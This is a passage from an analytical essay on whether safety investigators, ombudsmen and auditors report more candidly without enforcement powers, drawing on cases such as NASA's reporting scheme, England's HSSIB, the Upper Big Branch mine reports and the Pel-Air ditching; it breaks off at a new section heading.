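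The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) holds a mixed position. It would bar accident investigators from any part in criminal or liability proceedings, as supporters of separation want, but it treats this as one condition among many. It also wants investigators to have adequate funding, access to evidence wherever it is, and the final say over their own reports. They should tell prosecutors only about a short list of very serious crimes, such as murder, terrorism and serious corruption. ETSC distrusts one-off committees of inquiry because their powers depend on the circumstances in which they are set up. It also sees a possible flaw in the EU's aviation rules, which already keep safety investigations separate from blame, because Article 12 of the 2010 regulation requires investigators to share information with other authorities in certain circumstances.

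Ombudsmen have debated enforcement directly. In Northern Ireland, a person dissatisfied with the remedy after an ombudsman's investigation could take certain public bodies to the county court. When the Northern Ireland Assembly considered extending this to more bodies, the Liverpool University lawyer Brian Thompson advised against it in *Submission of Evidence on the Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsperson Bill*. In a study for the British government, he had found that people used the power overwhelmingly in employment disputes and that nobody had used it for almost 30 years. Thompson preferred political enforcement, in which the ombudsman lays a special report before elected members and a committee takes up the case. The UK Parliamentary Ombudsman had done this seven times, and the six completed cases all ended in a remedy the ombudsman accepted.

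Two serving ombudsmen asked for something similar. According to Oxford University Press' *Guidance on answering the pop quizzes*, a set of answers for law students, the Parliamentary and Local Government Ombudsmen wanted Parliament to let government departments refuse a recommendation only for "cogent reasons", a test from a 2008 Court of Appeal case. They also wanted the power to require local councils to respond, but did not ask for binding reports.

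Some of the best evidence for the protections view comes from England's local government ombudsmen, whom Thompson discussed in a 2008 article with Richard Kirkham and Trevor Buck. These ombudsmen could not enforce their recommendations, and at one stage councils failed to carry out up to 6 per cent of them. The body meant to support the ombudsmen consisted of representatives of local government, the sector they investigated. The government dissolved it, and Parliament changed the law so that a council that kept refusing could be required to publish a notice in a local newspaper. By 2008 the commonly cited success rate was over 99 per cent. The ombudsmen gained no enforcement power during this time, so enforcement power cannot explain the rise. But compliance did not improve straight after the reforms, and a slow change in councils' attitudes might have happened anyway.

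The same article also weakens the case for separation. Several private-sector ombudsmen in the UK can bind the firms they rule against, and the three lawyers knew of no major drawback. Yet Kirkham (2012), in *The 21st Century Ombudsman Enterprise*, gives separation some support, arguing that an ombudsman can be bold because nobody has to obey. If that is right, binding powers might make reports more cautious without anyone having recorded this as a drawback.

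The protections view also has an internal difficulty, because it relies on another body to enforce, and that body reads the published report. Suppose the ferry board from the earlier example reports that someone switched off the heat alarm for two years. The police can then work out whom to question without the engineers' interviews, and the engineers may foresee this. The board can leave out the detail, but then its report is less candid. In *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, Quick (2022) objects to this loss of candour on behalf of injured patients. Quick argued that secrecy under the bill that created a protected "safe space" for investigations in English health care would keep patients and families from learning why they had come to harm.

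### Protections need the consent of those in power

The main objection to the protections view is that governments and legislatures grant these protections, and they are often the people an honest report would embarrass. The law often guarantees audit institutions' independence on paper, but a 2023 survey of 166 of them, cited by OECD/IDI, found that the share with full access to the information they needed had fallen from 70 per cent in 2017 to under half. On average they published 69 per cent of their reports, down from 77 per cent in 2020, and 44 per cent of the institutions reported interference in their budgets. The overall index of independence fell by only one point, to 73 out of 100, but this was its third consecutive fall.

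Ombudsmen face similar pressure. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2019) expressed concern about threats to ombudsmen in many member states. The preamble to the Venice Commission's *Venice Principles*, a set of standards for ombudsmen, lists reprisals, budget cuts and narrower mandates among the attacks on the office. A supportive committee may not protect them. In 1975 the House of Commons voted along party lines to back the government in a dispute with the Parliamentary Ombudsman.

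Legal protection for testimony is just as vulnerable. Quick points out that the health bill listed five exceptions to the ban on disclosure and let the minister create more, so a nurse who testified would have to trust future ministers as well as the current law.

Protections that exist only by agreement are weaker still. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that AI companies sign contracts admitting outside supervisors with independent funding and the authority to stop certain work. They concede that such a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company that faces a stop can withdraw or move the work abroad, so they want legislation to follow. They also argue that evaluators need more than access and a right to publish, which puts them closer to those who want investigators to have more power.

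The objection is weaker than it seems, because a legislature can also repeal a power to fine or cut the funding of the body that holds it. A body may also keep its powers and not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and years of concerns about it, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The objection does weaken the hope that a well-drafted statute will settle the matter. When OECD/IDI asked 50 audit institutions what strengthened their independence, 58 per cent of the factors they named were informal, such as relationships, norms and trust. These are the institutions' own impressions, but if they are right, a good reputation is part of an investigator's security of office, and a new body has not had time to earn one.

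### Three questions of fact

All three sides could accept most of this and still disagree about what would happen if a legislature took enforcement power away from one investigator and changed nothing else. Their disagreement depends on how they answer the three questions in the table.

| Question | Favours separation | Favours more power | Favours other protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people tell more to those who cannot punish? | Yes, even when the law protects testimony equally | No: they tell as much or more to a body that can reward cooperation | Only until the law protects testimony equally |
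| Are reports blunter? | Yes, at equal security of office | No: they are softer, because the body needs companies' goodwill | Bluntness follows tenure, budget and the right to publish, whatever the powers |
| Are findings acted on? | Often enough that the gain in candour outweighs the refusals | Seldom, if the remedy is costly and nobody can compel it | Yes, where recipients must answer and another body can enforce |

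Supporters of separation and supporters of other protections both expect people to tell accident boards more than they tell the police. A "yes" to the first question would therefore settle little unless the law protected testimony equally in both cases.

The answers can also point in different directions. Suppose a board with no powers uncovers ten hazards and gets six fixed, while a regulator uncovers five and gets them all fixed. The regulator has the better record on uptake, but the board has made people safer. A legislature would need to know the size of each effect as well as its direction.

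### Why the evidence is hard to read

Bodies that differ in power also differ in many other ways. Blume and Voigt (2011), in *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?*, compared audit institutions in up to 40 countries. Differences in independence, mandate and organisation had no clear effect on fiscal policy, productivity, or government effectiveness and corruption, except that people perceived more corruption where the audit institution was a court. These results are only weak evidence against the protections view or against giving investigators more power. Countries also differ in wealth, legal tradition and politics, and 40 countries are too few to separate these influences. A country's productivity is also a poor measure of whether its auditors write honest reports.

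Offices also differ in their leadership. Ombudsmen have wide discretion over how they run their offices, and Kirkham notes that recent ones have included journalists, academics and human rights activists. A bold appointee might change an office's reports more than a new statute would. Kirkham favours fixed terms of medium length, fearing that an ombudsman who stays too long will grow stale. More security of office may therefore not always mean more candour.

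How candid people are also depends on what they are reporting. Quick doubts that aviation's experience with confidential reporting applies to hospitals. Most incidents that aviation staff report are near misses, which harmed nobody and are easier to admit.

Nobody runs randomised trials of legal powers. Legislatures tend to change them after a scandal, often along with the budget and the person in charge, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference.

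Bodies like the Chemical Safety Board usually compile their own figures on how many of their recommendations are adopted, which makes the figures less reliable. Recipients' statements may also differ from their actions. British governments, for example, have disputed an ombudsman's findings but still compensated the complainants. Much of the work leaves no public record. Chen suggests that New Zealand's Ombudsmen may rarely use their formal powers because private persuasion works well. It could equally be because they avoid hard cases.

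Candour is harder still to measure. A transcript doesn't show whether a witness successfully hid something or had nothing to hide. Researchers can tell only when other evidence contradicts the account, such as a recording, an internal email or a later inquiry. Closer scrutiny uncovers more contradictions, so counting them could make the most closely watched investigator appear to have the least honest witnesses.

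### Better comparisons

One good design compares two bodies that investigated the same event, such as OSHA and the Chemical Safety Board after the explosions in Columbus and Clairton. Because both investigated the same facts, differences between their reports are more likely to come from the bodies themselves. Those differences may still come from the bodies' different purposes or from the order of interviews, since witnesses may have seen a lawyer before the second body interviews them. If one body can read the other's files, a careful witness will tell both the same story. The ideal evidence would be transcripts of the same people answering the same questions for each body. But laws that protect testimony usually keep those transcripts from researchers, which makes stronger protections harder to evaluate.

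The other good design follows one body before and after its powers change, so the subject and often many of the staff stay the same. If the change follows a scandal, the body would probably have improved a little anyway, and comparing it with a similar body whose powers stayed the same helps to correct for that. Canadian provinces allow such a comparison. In a parliamentary committee's debate on whether an ombudsman-style office should be able to issue orders, recorded on openparliament.ca, one speaker complained of "a lot of hand-waving and anecdotal evidence" and pointed out that Ontario and British Columbia already had such powers. A researcher could track complaints and refusals in a province before and after it gained the power, and compare them with those in a province that never did.

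## Do people tell more to investigators who cannot punish them?

A witness deciding whether to talk has to guess who will read the statement. Suppose the witness gains B from speaking, such as a clear conscience or the hope of protecting the next crew, and would lose L if punished. If q is the chance that the statement reaches someone who can punish the witness, a witness who weighs nothing else will speak if B is greater than q times L.

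One of the engineers on the imaginary ferry switched off a faulty alarm. Losing his job would hurt him far more than speaking would help, so let B be 2 and L be 50. He will talk only if q is below 2/50, or 4 per cent. The values of q in the table are invented.

| Who is asking | q | Expected loss | Does he talk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can use anything he says | 10% | 5 | No |
| An investigator that cannot punish, but whose notes the regulator can request | 6% | 3 | No |
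| An investigator that cannot punish, with protected testimony | 1% | 0.5 | Yes |
| A regulator whose enforcement staff may not see his statement | 3% | 1.5 | Yes |

The engineer keeps quiet with an investigator who cannot punish him if the regulator can request the notes. He talks to the regulator in the last row, even though it could fine his employer. He also says nothing if the police, the regulator and his employer each have a separate 2 per cent chance of seeing the statement, because the chance that at least one of them sees it is about 5.9 per cent.

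He can also tell part of the story. Suppose he gains 2 from each fact he reveals, but risks losing 10 by admitting that the alarm was faulty and 50 by admitting that he switched it off. If q is 10 per cent, the expected losses are 1 and 5, so he reports the fault but leaves out the most important fact, that he switched the alarm off.

Lawmakers can change L as well as q. If a promise of immunity cut the engineer's loss from 50 to 10, he would admit to the switch at any q below 20 per cent. In the real cases below, q and L changed together, which makes the cases hard to interpret.

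### The scheme that received no reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots. United also told the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Linda Connell, a director of the reporting scheme that NASA later ran, told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that the FAA had not known what to do with the information.

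The FAA opened its own reporting programme in April 1975, but six months later it had received no reports. The pilots' union told the agency that someone else would have to receive the information.

*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) gives two reasons why pilots stayed away from the FAA. The agency wrote the rules and punished people who broke them. Pilots had also supplied information for an earlier FAA study of near collisions, and they believed the agency had manipulated some of the data and left some out. A body that cannot punish anyone could lose people's trust just as easily if they believed it had mishandled their information.

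In April 1976 the FAA handed the reporting programme to NASA, which has no authority over pilots. The FAA has since said it recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Billings, who managed the NASA programme, recorded that it received 1,464 reports in its first three months.

The two agencies had agreed on protections that reduced both q and L. NASA's analysts removed anything that could identify the reporter, aiming to do so within 72 hours, and destroyed the original after 45 days. The FAA also waived disciplinary action against everyone involved in an incident if one of them had reported it to NASA in time. Reports were due within five days, or within 15 if the reporter notified NASA within five.

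The protection had limits. NASA sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the reporter's name and a copy to the FAA. In cases of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the FAA could not use the report but could still punish the pilot on evidence it found elsewhere. So a pilot could safely report straying from his assigned altitude, but not scraping a wingtip badly enough for it to count as an accident.

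The FAA had the same powers in 1976 as in 1975. Pilots sent it no reports but sent NASA more than a thousand, so it evidently mattered to them who received the reports. But the scheme had attractions besides NASA's lack of power. Eisenbraun recounts that the FAA also sought support from the main aviation organisations, including those of pilots and controllers, and they agreed to recommend the scheme once references to particular airlines and aircraft models had been dropped from the database. An endorsement from their own union may have mattered to pilots as much as NASA's involvement.

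In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, announced a plan to end what he called the scheme's "blanket immunity", because the agency believed it could no longer enforce its rules properly. Pilots' groups protested, and Bond accepted a compromise with them and the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA. The FAA still funds the scheme and offers limited immunity to people who use it.

### Reporting to the regulator in Denmark

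In 2001, Denmark's parliament required air traffic controllers, pilots and others to report safety incidents. The law protected them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, and made it an offence to reveal who had reported. The protection did not cover sabotage or intoxication. The reports went to the civil aviation authority, which licensed the people who made them.

In the year before the law, Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, counted about 15 reported losses of separation, in which two aircraft came closer than the rules allow. In the first year under the law, it counted 40 to 50 of these and about 980 reports of all kinds.

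This is a good case for the protections view, because people reported even though the reports went to a regulator. But the law also made it an offence not to report. A controller might have filed because he felt safe or because he now had to, and the totals don't show which.

### More reports or franker ones

The NASA scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The total has now passed 2.3 million. NASA described the 2023 surge as a positive sign, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*.

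People read such numbers in whichever direction suits them. When reports to a similar scheme for American charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that safety might have improved, though it acknowledged that fewer people might be taking part. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026) records a British MP, Sojan Joseph, telling a committee in July 2026 that patient safety incidents in the country had risen by 62 per cent between 2015 and 2022, by which he meant that care had become less safe. If staff chose to record those incidents, the rise would be a sign of health by NASA's reading.

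More reports do not necessarily mean franker ones, because pilots may file mainly to get immunity. If the penalty for a mistake is large, even a small chance that the FAA already knows about it can give a pilot a stronger reason to file than the wish to help other pilots. NASA returns part of the form to him as proof that he filed, but immunity gives him little reason to explain why he made the mistake.

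Analysts seldom question reporters further, so most reports contain only what the reporter chose to include. By Eisenbraun's figures, analysts in the scheme's early years tried to call back about 16 per cent of reporters and reached about 70 per cent of those, or roughly one in nine overall. Connell later told InvestigateWest that only 20 per cent of reports got full processing, which includes contacting the reporter, and that funding had been flat since 1997.

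However, Billings counted 1,407 of the first 1,464 reports as relevant to air safety. NASA sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards based on these reports. The FAA and others replied about 108 of the alerts, and in 70 of those cases somebody was taking action. Pilots who cared only about immunity would probably not have produced that many useful leads. But a pilot can report a badly marked taxiway without admitting fault, so he risks little by doing so under any scheme.

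The alternative explanation is weakest for 1975 and 1976, because a scheme with no reports has no candour to dilute. It is much stronger for the growth since then, which may be partly due to heavier air traffic or to pilots getting used to reporting. In Denmark, reported losses of separation roughly tripled, but most of the 980 reports were about something else. This is what one would expect if protection led people to make many admissions that carried little personal risk and fewer that carried a lot.

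It would be better to start with mistakes that are recorded whether or not anyone reports them, such as altitude errors on radar, and measure what share of them the crews reported and how fully. NASA's protections prevent this, because analysts remove the pilot's name from a report after three days and nobody can then match the report to a radar track.

### Two investigations of one crash

The US Air Force comes closer than anyone to putting the same witnesses through two kinds of inquiry, which the Supreme Court described in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). The collateral investigation gathered evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action. Its witnesses testified under oath, and its record was public. The safety investigation existed only to prevent more accidents. Its witnesses were not under oath, and the Air Force promised to use their statements only for that purpose.

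The courts had already protected that promise in *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963). A man hurt in the crash of a B-25 bomber was suing a manufacturer and wanted the Air Force's safety report. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that investigators had obtained much of their information by promising confidentiality, and that disclosure would hamper later investigations. It protected the witnesses' statements and the investigators' deliberations, but not what Air Force mechanics had found in the wreckage, because releasing those findings would not discourage future witnesses.

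*Weber Aircraft* was a harder test of the promise of confidentiality. A pilot who was seriously injured when he ejected from his aircraft sued the companies behind the ejection equipment. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the companies requested the confidential statements of the pilot and of the airman who had looked after his parachute gear. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, mostly because the Act exempts documents that a litigant could not normally obtain in a civil case. If the companies could get the statements by filing a request, they could avoid the protection that *Machin* had established.

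Neither court measured whether witnesses said more in the safety investigation. The judges relied on the Air Force's view that witnesses would, much as the judge in the Shoreham air show case relied on a prediction. Because the Air Force's arrangement depends on keeping the safety statements confidential, outsiders cannot compare them with the public record to check whether witnesses did say more.

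The case is still a problem for supporters of separation. Few employers have as much power over a witness as an air force, which can discipline, ground or prosecute him. If airmen speak more freely in the safety investigation, they do so because they believe the promise, even though the officers they speak to belong to the service that can punish them.

### The safe space in English health care

England modelled its health investigator on the accident boards. Jeremy Hunt, who set it up as Health Secretary, told MPs in May 2026 that aviation seemed much better than medicine at learning from mistakes, and that he had wanted something similar for hospitals. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch opened inside the National Health Service (NHS) in 2017, without its own statute. The Health and Care Act 2022 replaced it with the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began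 work in October 2023 with about 50 staff. HSSIB can enter premises and demand evidence, but it cannot punish anyone and does not attribute blame.

The Act also created the safe space, a ban on disclosing what people tell the investigators. The government strengthened its commitment to the ban late in the bill's passage. In *Health and Care Bill, Lords Amendments, 30th March 2022* (2022), Philippa Whitford thanks ministers for accepting an amendment on the point, which she had been raising since the bill's second reading. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, told MPs that despite the ban she can release material where there is criminal liability or a significant regulatory breach, but that she sets a very high bar for doing so. In the ferry example's terms, q is low but not zero for an English nurse.

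Patients object that they lose out when staff speak in private. Under their duty of candour in English law, health providers must tell patients and families when something has gone wrong. Beaumont (2026), in *The conflict between the safe space and duty of candour in healthcare*, argues that this duty conflicts with the safe space and that the law must balance the two carefully. Suppose a nurse tells HSSIB, and nobody else, that she gave a patient the wrong dose. HSSIB may publish a good report on how hospitals label drugs, but the patient's family may never learn what happened.

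The safe space deprives the family of the truth only if the nurse would otherwise have told the hospital. If she would have kept quiet, the family loses nothing and future patients benefit. HSSIB does not replace the hospital's own inquiry or stop a regulator from investigating the same case, so the family still has other ways to learn what happened, though they are poor. According to Hunt, who also introduced the duty of candour, hospital lawyers regularly advise trusts to say nothing after a death because a court case may follow. When families hear nothing, the lawyers may be more to blame than the safe space.

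Patients use the protection too. Benneyworth said that some worry about how their hospital will treat them if it learns that they have complained.

The best evidence that the safe space changes what people say is a remark that HSSIB's staff often hear: "We tell you this, but we wouldn't tell a regulatory body." Benneyworth quoted it in evidence published by the UK Parliament. It is second-hand, and she was defending her organisation against abolition, but some of what people told HSSIB supports her. National guidance tells staff not to use risk assessment tools for self-harm, but HSSIB found that everyone on the mental health wards it looked at was using them. In TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness* (2026), Benneyworth explained that the computer system would not let staff past the first screen until they had ticked a box, and that they were afraid of facing a coroner who asked about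 the tools. An inspector checking for compliance could have found the ticked boxes, but the fear of the coroner is harder to find without asking someone who is willing to admit it.

### The plan to move HSSIB into a regulator

In July 2025 Penny Dash, the chair of NHS England, published her review of patient safety for the government. She thought the field was overcrowded, with 150 or more organisations, and recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The government agreed and included the move in its Health Bill in May 2026.

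Ministers said the safe space would survive. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) promised that CQC staff outside the investigation unit would have no access to protected material unless a statutory exception applied. The department also expected hospitals to pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator. This is the mildest form of the argument for giving investigators more power. Dash also argued that the CQC is well placed to notice which problems need deep investigation because it visits hospitals and care homes every day. Benneyworth told MPs that the CQC already shared such concerns with HSSIB, and that some investigations had started from what its inspectors saw.

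Hunt gave the example of a midwife who tells investigators about a failure in her unit that breached the regulations. The CQC's enforcement staff may then have a legal duty to pursue information held elsewhere in their organisation. Even if lawyers solved that problem, she might not believe them, and might fear that the CQC would close her unit. In his second example, the regulator punishes nobody directly. A surgeon admits that he was tired on the morning of an operation, the regulator criticises the hospital, and the hospital fires the surgeon. A witness who considers this possibility will care about anyone who might act on the regulator's findings, including their employer.

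The CQC's warning deserves more weight than HSSIB's because it ran against the CQC's interest in gaining the new functions. The CQC told MPs that it had yet to determine whether any working arrangement could "completely resolve this conflict", as Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* reports. It foresaw that its regulatory arm might ask the High Court for protected material while its investigators opposed the request. But the warning concerned the legal conflict, and the CQC had no more data than anyone else on how witnesses would behave.

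Benneyworth told MPs in June that the bill's definition of "connected individuals" could let anyone working at the CQC see protected material. She wanted a legal duty on the CQC to protect the safe space, and suggested that separate leadership and a separate identity inside the regulator might be a workable compromise. She also thought that people would treat her investigators as part of the regulator if they merely shared its email address. Carl Macrae, a professor who studies safety investigation, doubted that any wording of the bill could make the merger work.

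Karin Smyth, the health minister steering the bill, replied in July that it already restricted disclosure to the CQC's regulatory side and limited the use of reports in court. On paper, this matches the last row of the ferry table, a regulator that restricts what its investigators can share with its enforcement staff. Her critics were concerned with what the midwife would believe. Layla Moran, who chairs the Commons health committee, had told the House that nobody could legislate for the perception of independence.

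The government backed down in October 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported that ministers had dropped the plan while the bill was in the House of Lords. On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care updated its account of the bill to say that HSSIB would keep its current legal status.

Because of the reversal, researchers lost a chance to test whether witnesses are more candid with investigators who lack enforcement power. The transfer would have put the same investigators, with nearly the same legal protection, inside an organisation that can prosecute. Researchers could have counted how many hospitals still invited the investigators in and how many staff still agreed to talk. A fall in either would have been the clearest sign yet that people care who the investigator works for as well as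 what legal protection they have.

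## Do investigators without enforcement power write blunter reports?

Outsiders can compare the reports that different investigators publish, but seldom what witnesses told them in private. Five bodies with different powers wrote a total of six reports on the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia.

### Six reports on one mine

On 5 April 2010 methane caught fire deep in the mine, probably when a cutting machine struck sandstone. The fire set off a gas explosion that threw coal dust into the air, and the dust then exploded through miles of tunnels, killing 29 miners. Mine operators are supposed to cover coal dust with crushed limestone, known as rock dust, so that it cannot burn, but Massey Energy, which owned the mine, had used far too little. Massey blamed a "massive inundation" of natural gas, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Massey Disputes Critical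 State Report* (2011). The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) tested that theory and rejected it.

MSHA can fine mine companies and order miners out of dangerous areas. It investigated jointly with the state's mine regulator, which can also impose fines. The governor, Joe Manchin, appointed a panel that had no such powers, led by Davitt McAteer, who had run MSHA from 1994 to 2000. Its members sat in on nearly all the witness interviews. All three bodies therefore heard much the same testimony, so the differences between their reports probably have little to do with what witnesses chose to tell each of them.

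*Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011) lists 18 officials who refused interviews when the state subpoenaed them, including Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, and its vice-president for safety. Seventeen invoked the constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and a lawyer for the other called the subpoena unlawful. The federal government was also conducting a criminal investigation, so silence was the safe choice whoever asked the questions. The three bodies interviewed people together, so nobody found out whether any of the 18 would have talked to the panel alone.

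MSHA was blunt about the company, tracing the explosion to Massey's "unlawful policies and practices". It described how managers kept one set of safety records for inspectors and another for themselves, threatened people who stopped work over hazards, and had staff warn miners underground when inspectors arrived. McAteer's panel, which could not punish anyone, wrote that Massey had run its mines "in a profoundly reckless manner". The harshest language came from the United Mine Workers of America's *Industrial Homicide* (2011). The union also had the worst access. The mine's workers had asked it to represent them, but MSHA kept it out of the interviews, and it saw only 25 transcripts from more than 300.

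The state regulator, the West Virginia Office of Miners' Health, Safety & Training, was more restrained. It wrote in the conclusions of its *Report of Investigation into the Mine Explosion at the Upper Big Branch* (2012) that hazards were "not corrected in a timely manner", without naming the company that should have corrected them. The office did cite 253 violations and single out two foremen, whom the law allowed it to fine no more than $250 each, according to the Associated Press (2012).

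The reports disagreed more about the regulators. MSHA assigned staff from outside the district to review its enforcement. MSHA (2012) found that inspectors' failures to follow policy had compromised enforcement, but found no evidence that those failures had caused the explosion. At the Labor Secretary's request, the director of NIOSH, the workplace research institute, appointed four outside experts to check the review. The Independent Assessment Panel's report, *An Independent Panel Assessment of an Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), accepted that Massey had caused the explosion but said the review "understates the role" MSHA could have played in preventing it.

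The experts found that inspectors could not have prevented the first spark. But inspectors had visited the passage at the end of the cutting machine's track four times in the months before the explosion, and should have noticed that the roof lacked supports required by the mine's approved plan. Part of that roof fell, which restricted the airflow and let methane collect. Inspectors also saw dangerous amounts of coal dust and did not act as they should have. The experts concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it.

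| Report | Could its authors punish? | On Massey | On the mine regulators | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSHA, on the accident | Yes | Unlawful practices were the root cause | Massey deceived them | 269 people; some refused |
| West Virginia Office of Miners' Health, Safety & Training | Yes | Every defence against explosions failed | State inspectors judged rock dust by eye; state law gave too little control over ventilation | Joint interviews; 18 refused its subpoenas |
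| McAteer and colleagues | No | Profoundly reckless | MSHA "failed its duty as the watchdog"; the state failed too | Nearly all the joint interviews; the same 18 refused |
| United Mine Workers of America | No | "Industrial homicide" | Both had the authority to shut the mine and did not | Shut out by MSHA |
| MSHA, on itself | Yes | Caused the explosion | Lapses compromised enforcement but did not cause the explosion | 88 MSHA employees |
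| Independent Assessment Panel | No | Caused the explosion | Better enforcement might have prevented it | Read 28 of the 88 transcripts |

An agency's review of itself can be accurate on every point and still reach too mild a conclusion. The outside experts found no instance of MSHA's reviewers concealing or misrepresenting what employees had told them. But the reviewers narrowly interpreted MSHA's policy, which was to compare the agency's conduct with its rules, and never asked whether better enforcement would have prevented the explosion. They also sometimes asked colleagues leading questions.

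The experts also compared the findings with those of five reviews of earlier mine disasters, four carried out by MSHA and one by outsiders. All five reviews identified incomplete inspections, weak supervision and failures to notice when operators departed from their approved plans. On this evidence, insiders can list an agency's lapses about as well as outsiders can, but they are less willing to spell out what the lapses led to.

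McAteer's panel went further than the NIOSH experts. It pointed out that MSHA did not use its sanction for repeat offenders, known as "pattern of violations" status, until a year after the explosion. It criticised the state almost as harshly, which had 52 inspectors for 261 underground mines. A mine operator who disliked an inspector's decision could telephone the governor's office, and the panel thought the possibility of interference could discourage inspectors. The panel was criticising part of the administration of the governor who had appointed it.

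The outside critics had ties of their own. The first of three serious gas incidents at the mine happened in 1997, while McAteer ran MSHA. His panel mentions that incident, but bases its complaint about ignored warnings on advice that MSHA's engineers gave after the incidents of 2003 and 2004. The reason may only be that the engineers put their advice in writing then. One of the four NIOSH experts, Michael Sapko, had helped invent a meter that shows at once whether a tunnel has enough rock dust. McAteer's panel criticised NIOSH for failing to get the meter into mines after 20 years of work, an issue the experts' brief did not cover.

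### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In its final report, published in 2007, the Chemical Safety Board blamed failings at every level of BP and wrote that the directors had not effectively overseen the company's safety culture or its programmes for preventing major accidents. The board also criticised OSHA, which had inspected the refinery after earlier deaths but had not recognised the risk of a catastrophe. In the decade before the explosion, federal OSHA had not carried out its most thorough kind of planned inspection at any refinery.

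OSHA was severe towards BP as well. In September 2005 it fined the company about $21 million for some 300 violations, a record at the time. In 2009 it proposed another $87 million after finding that BP had left many of the hazards in place. But OSHA's citations do not mention its own inspections, because a citation lists an employer's violations. The two agencies' output therefore differs partly because they were writing different types of document. At Upper Big Branch, the regulator at least published a review of its own conduct.

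At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP appointed and paid for a third inquiry, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker. The Baker panel also reported in 2007, and found that BP had failed to provide effective leadership on process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. It was gentler on the directors, who it said had relied on information from management. BP's funding may have influenced this, but BP had also not asked the panel to determine the cause of the explosion or assign blame.

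### A board with almost no powers

The US Cyber Safety Review Board had far fewer powers than the Chemical Safety Board and could not compel anyone to give evidence. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security, and its members were federal officials and private experts. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and steal emails from senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The board published its review in April 2024, calling the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also criticized Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for months.

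Microsoft cooperated, so the board's lack of subpoena power did not prevent a harsh report. The board still could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key, because Microsoft itself did not know. A company with more to hide might have given the board much less information.

The board was more independent of Microsoft than of the government. Biden's order had told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into several federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security. The board instead reviewed a flaw in widely used software, and ProPublica reported in 2024 that it had never reviewed SolarWinds. Officials said that others had already studied the attack closely. That may be true, but a review would have required a board led by a Homeland Security official to examine that department's own defences.

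In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Because the order covered every committee, it does not look like retaliation for the Microsoft report, but it does show that the board's members had little protection from dismissal. They had still written bluntly about a powerful company, though they had not had to write at length about the officials who could dismiss them.

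### An investigator that went easy on a regulator

Supporters of separation would expect the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) to be candid, because it cannot punish anyone and can compel evidence. It had also become a separate statutory agency a few months before the accident that damaged its reputation. On 18 November 2009, a small Pel-Air jet flying a patient from Samoa to Australia could not land to refuel on Norfolk Island because of bad weather, and the crew ditched in the sea at night. All six people on board survived.

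Early in its investigation, the ATSB told the aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), that pilots had too little guidance on when to divert if the weather at a remote island got worse, and that this was a critical safety issue. After discussions with CASA, the ATSB downgraded the issue to minor. Its 2012 report concentrated on the pilot's planning and decisions, and contained little about Pel-Air's management or CASA's supervision of the company.

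An Australian Senate committee published a scathing report in 2013. It criticised the downgrading and CASA's failure to give the ATSB an internal document that described weaknesses in CASA's own oversight. The ATSB had the power to demand the document but did not know it existed.

The ATSB then asked its Canadian counterpart to review its methods. The Canadians reported in 2014 that the methods were sound but that the Pel-Air investigators had not followed them properly. They attributed much of the trouble to an early misunderstanding about which agency would examine what, which left the ATSB with too little information about the company. This explanation is less sinister than the Senate committee's but compatible with it, because an investigator that wants good relations with a regulator has less reason to clear up such a misunderstanding.

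The ATSB reopened the case, recovered the flight recorder from the seabed and published a second report in 2017. The new report was more than 500 pages long and covered Pel-Air's procedures and CASA's oversight in detail. The agency had the same legal powers as in 2012, so those powers cannot explain the difference between the reports. By 2017, senators, journalists and foreign investigators had publicly examined its first report.

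### When governments investigate their own airlines

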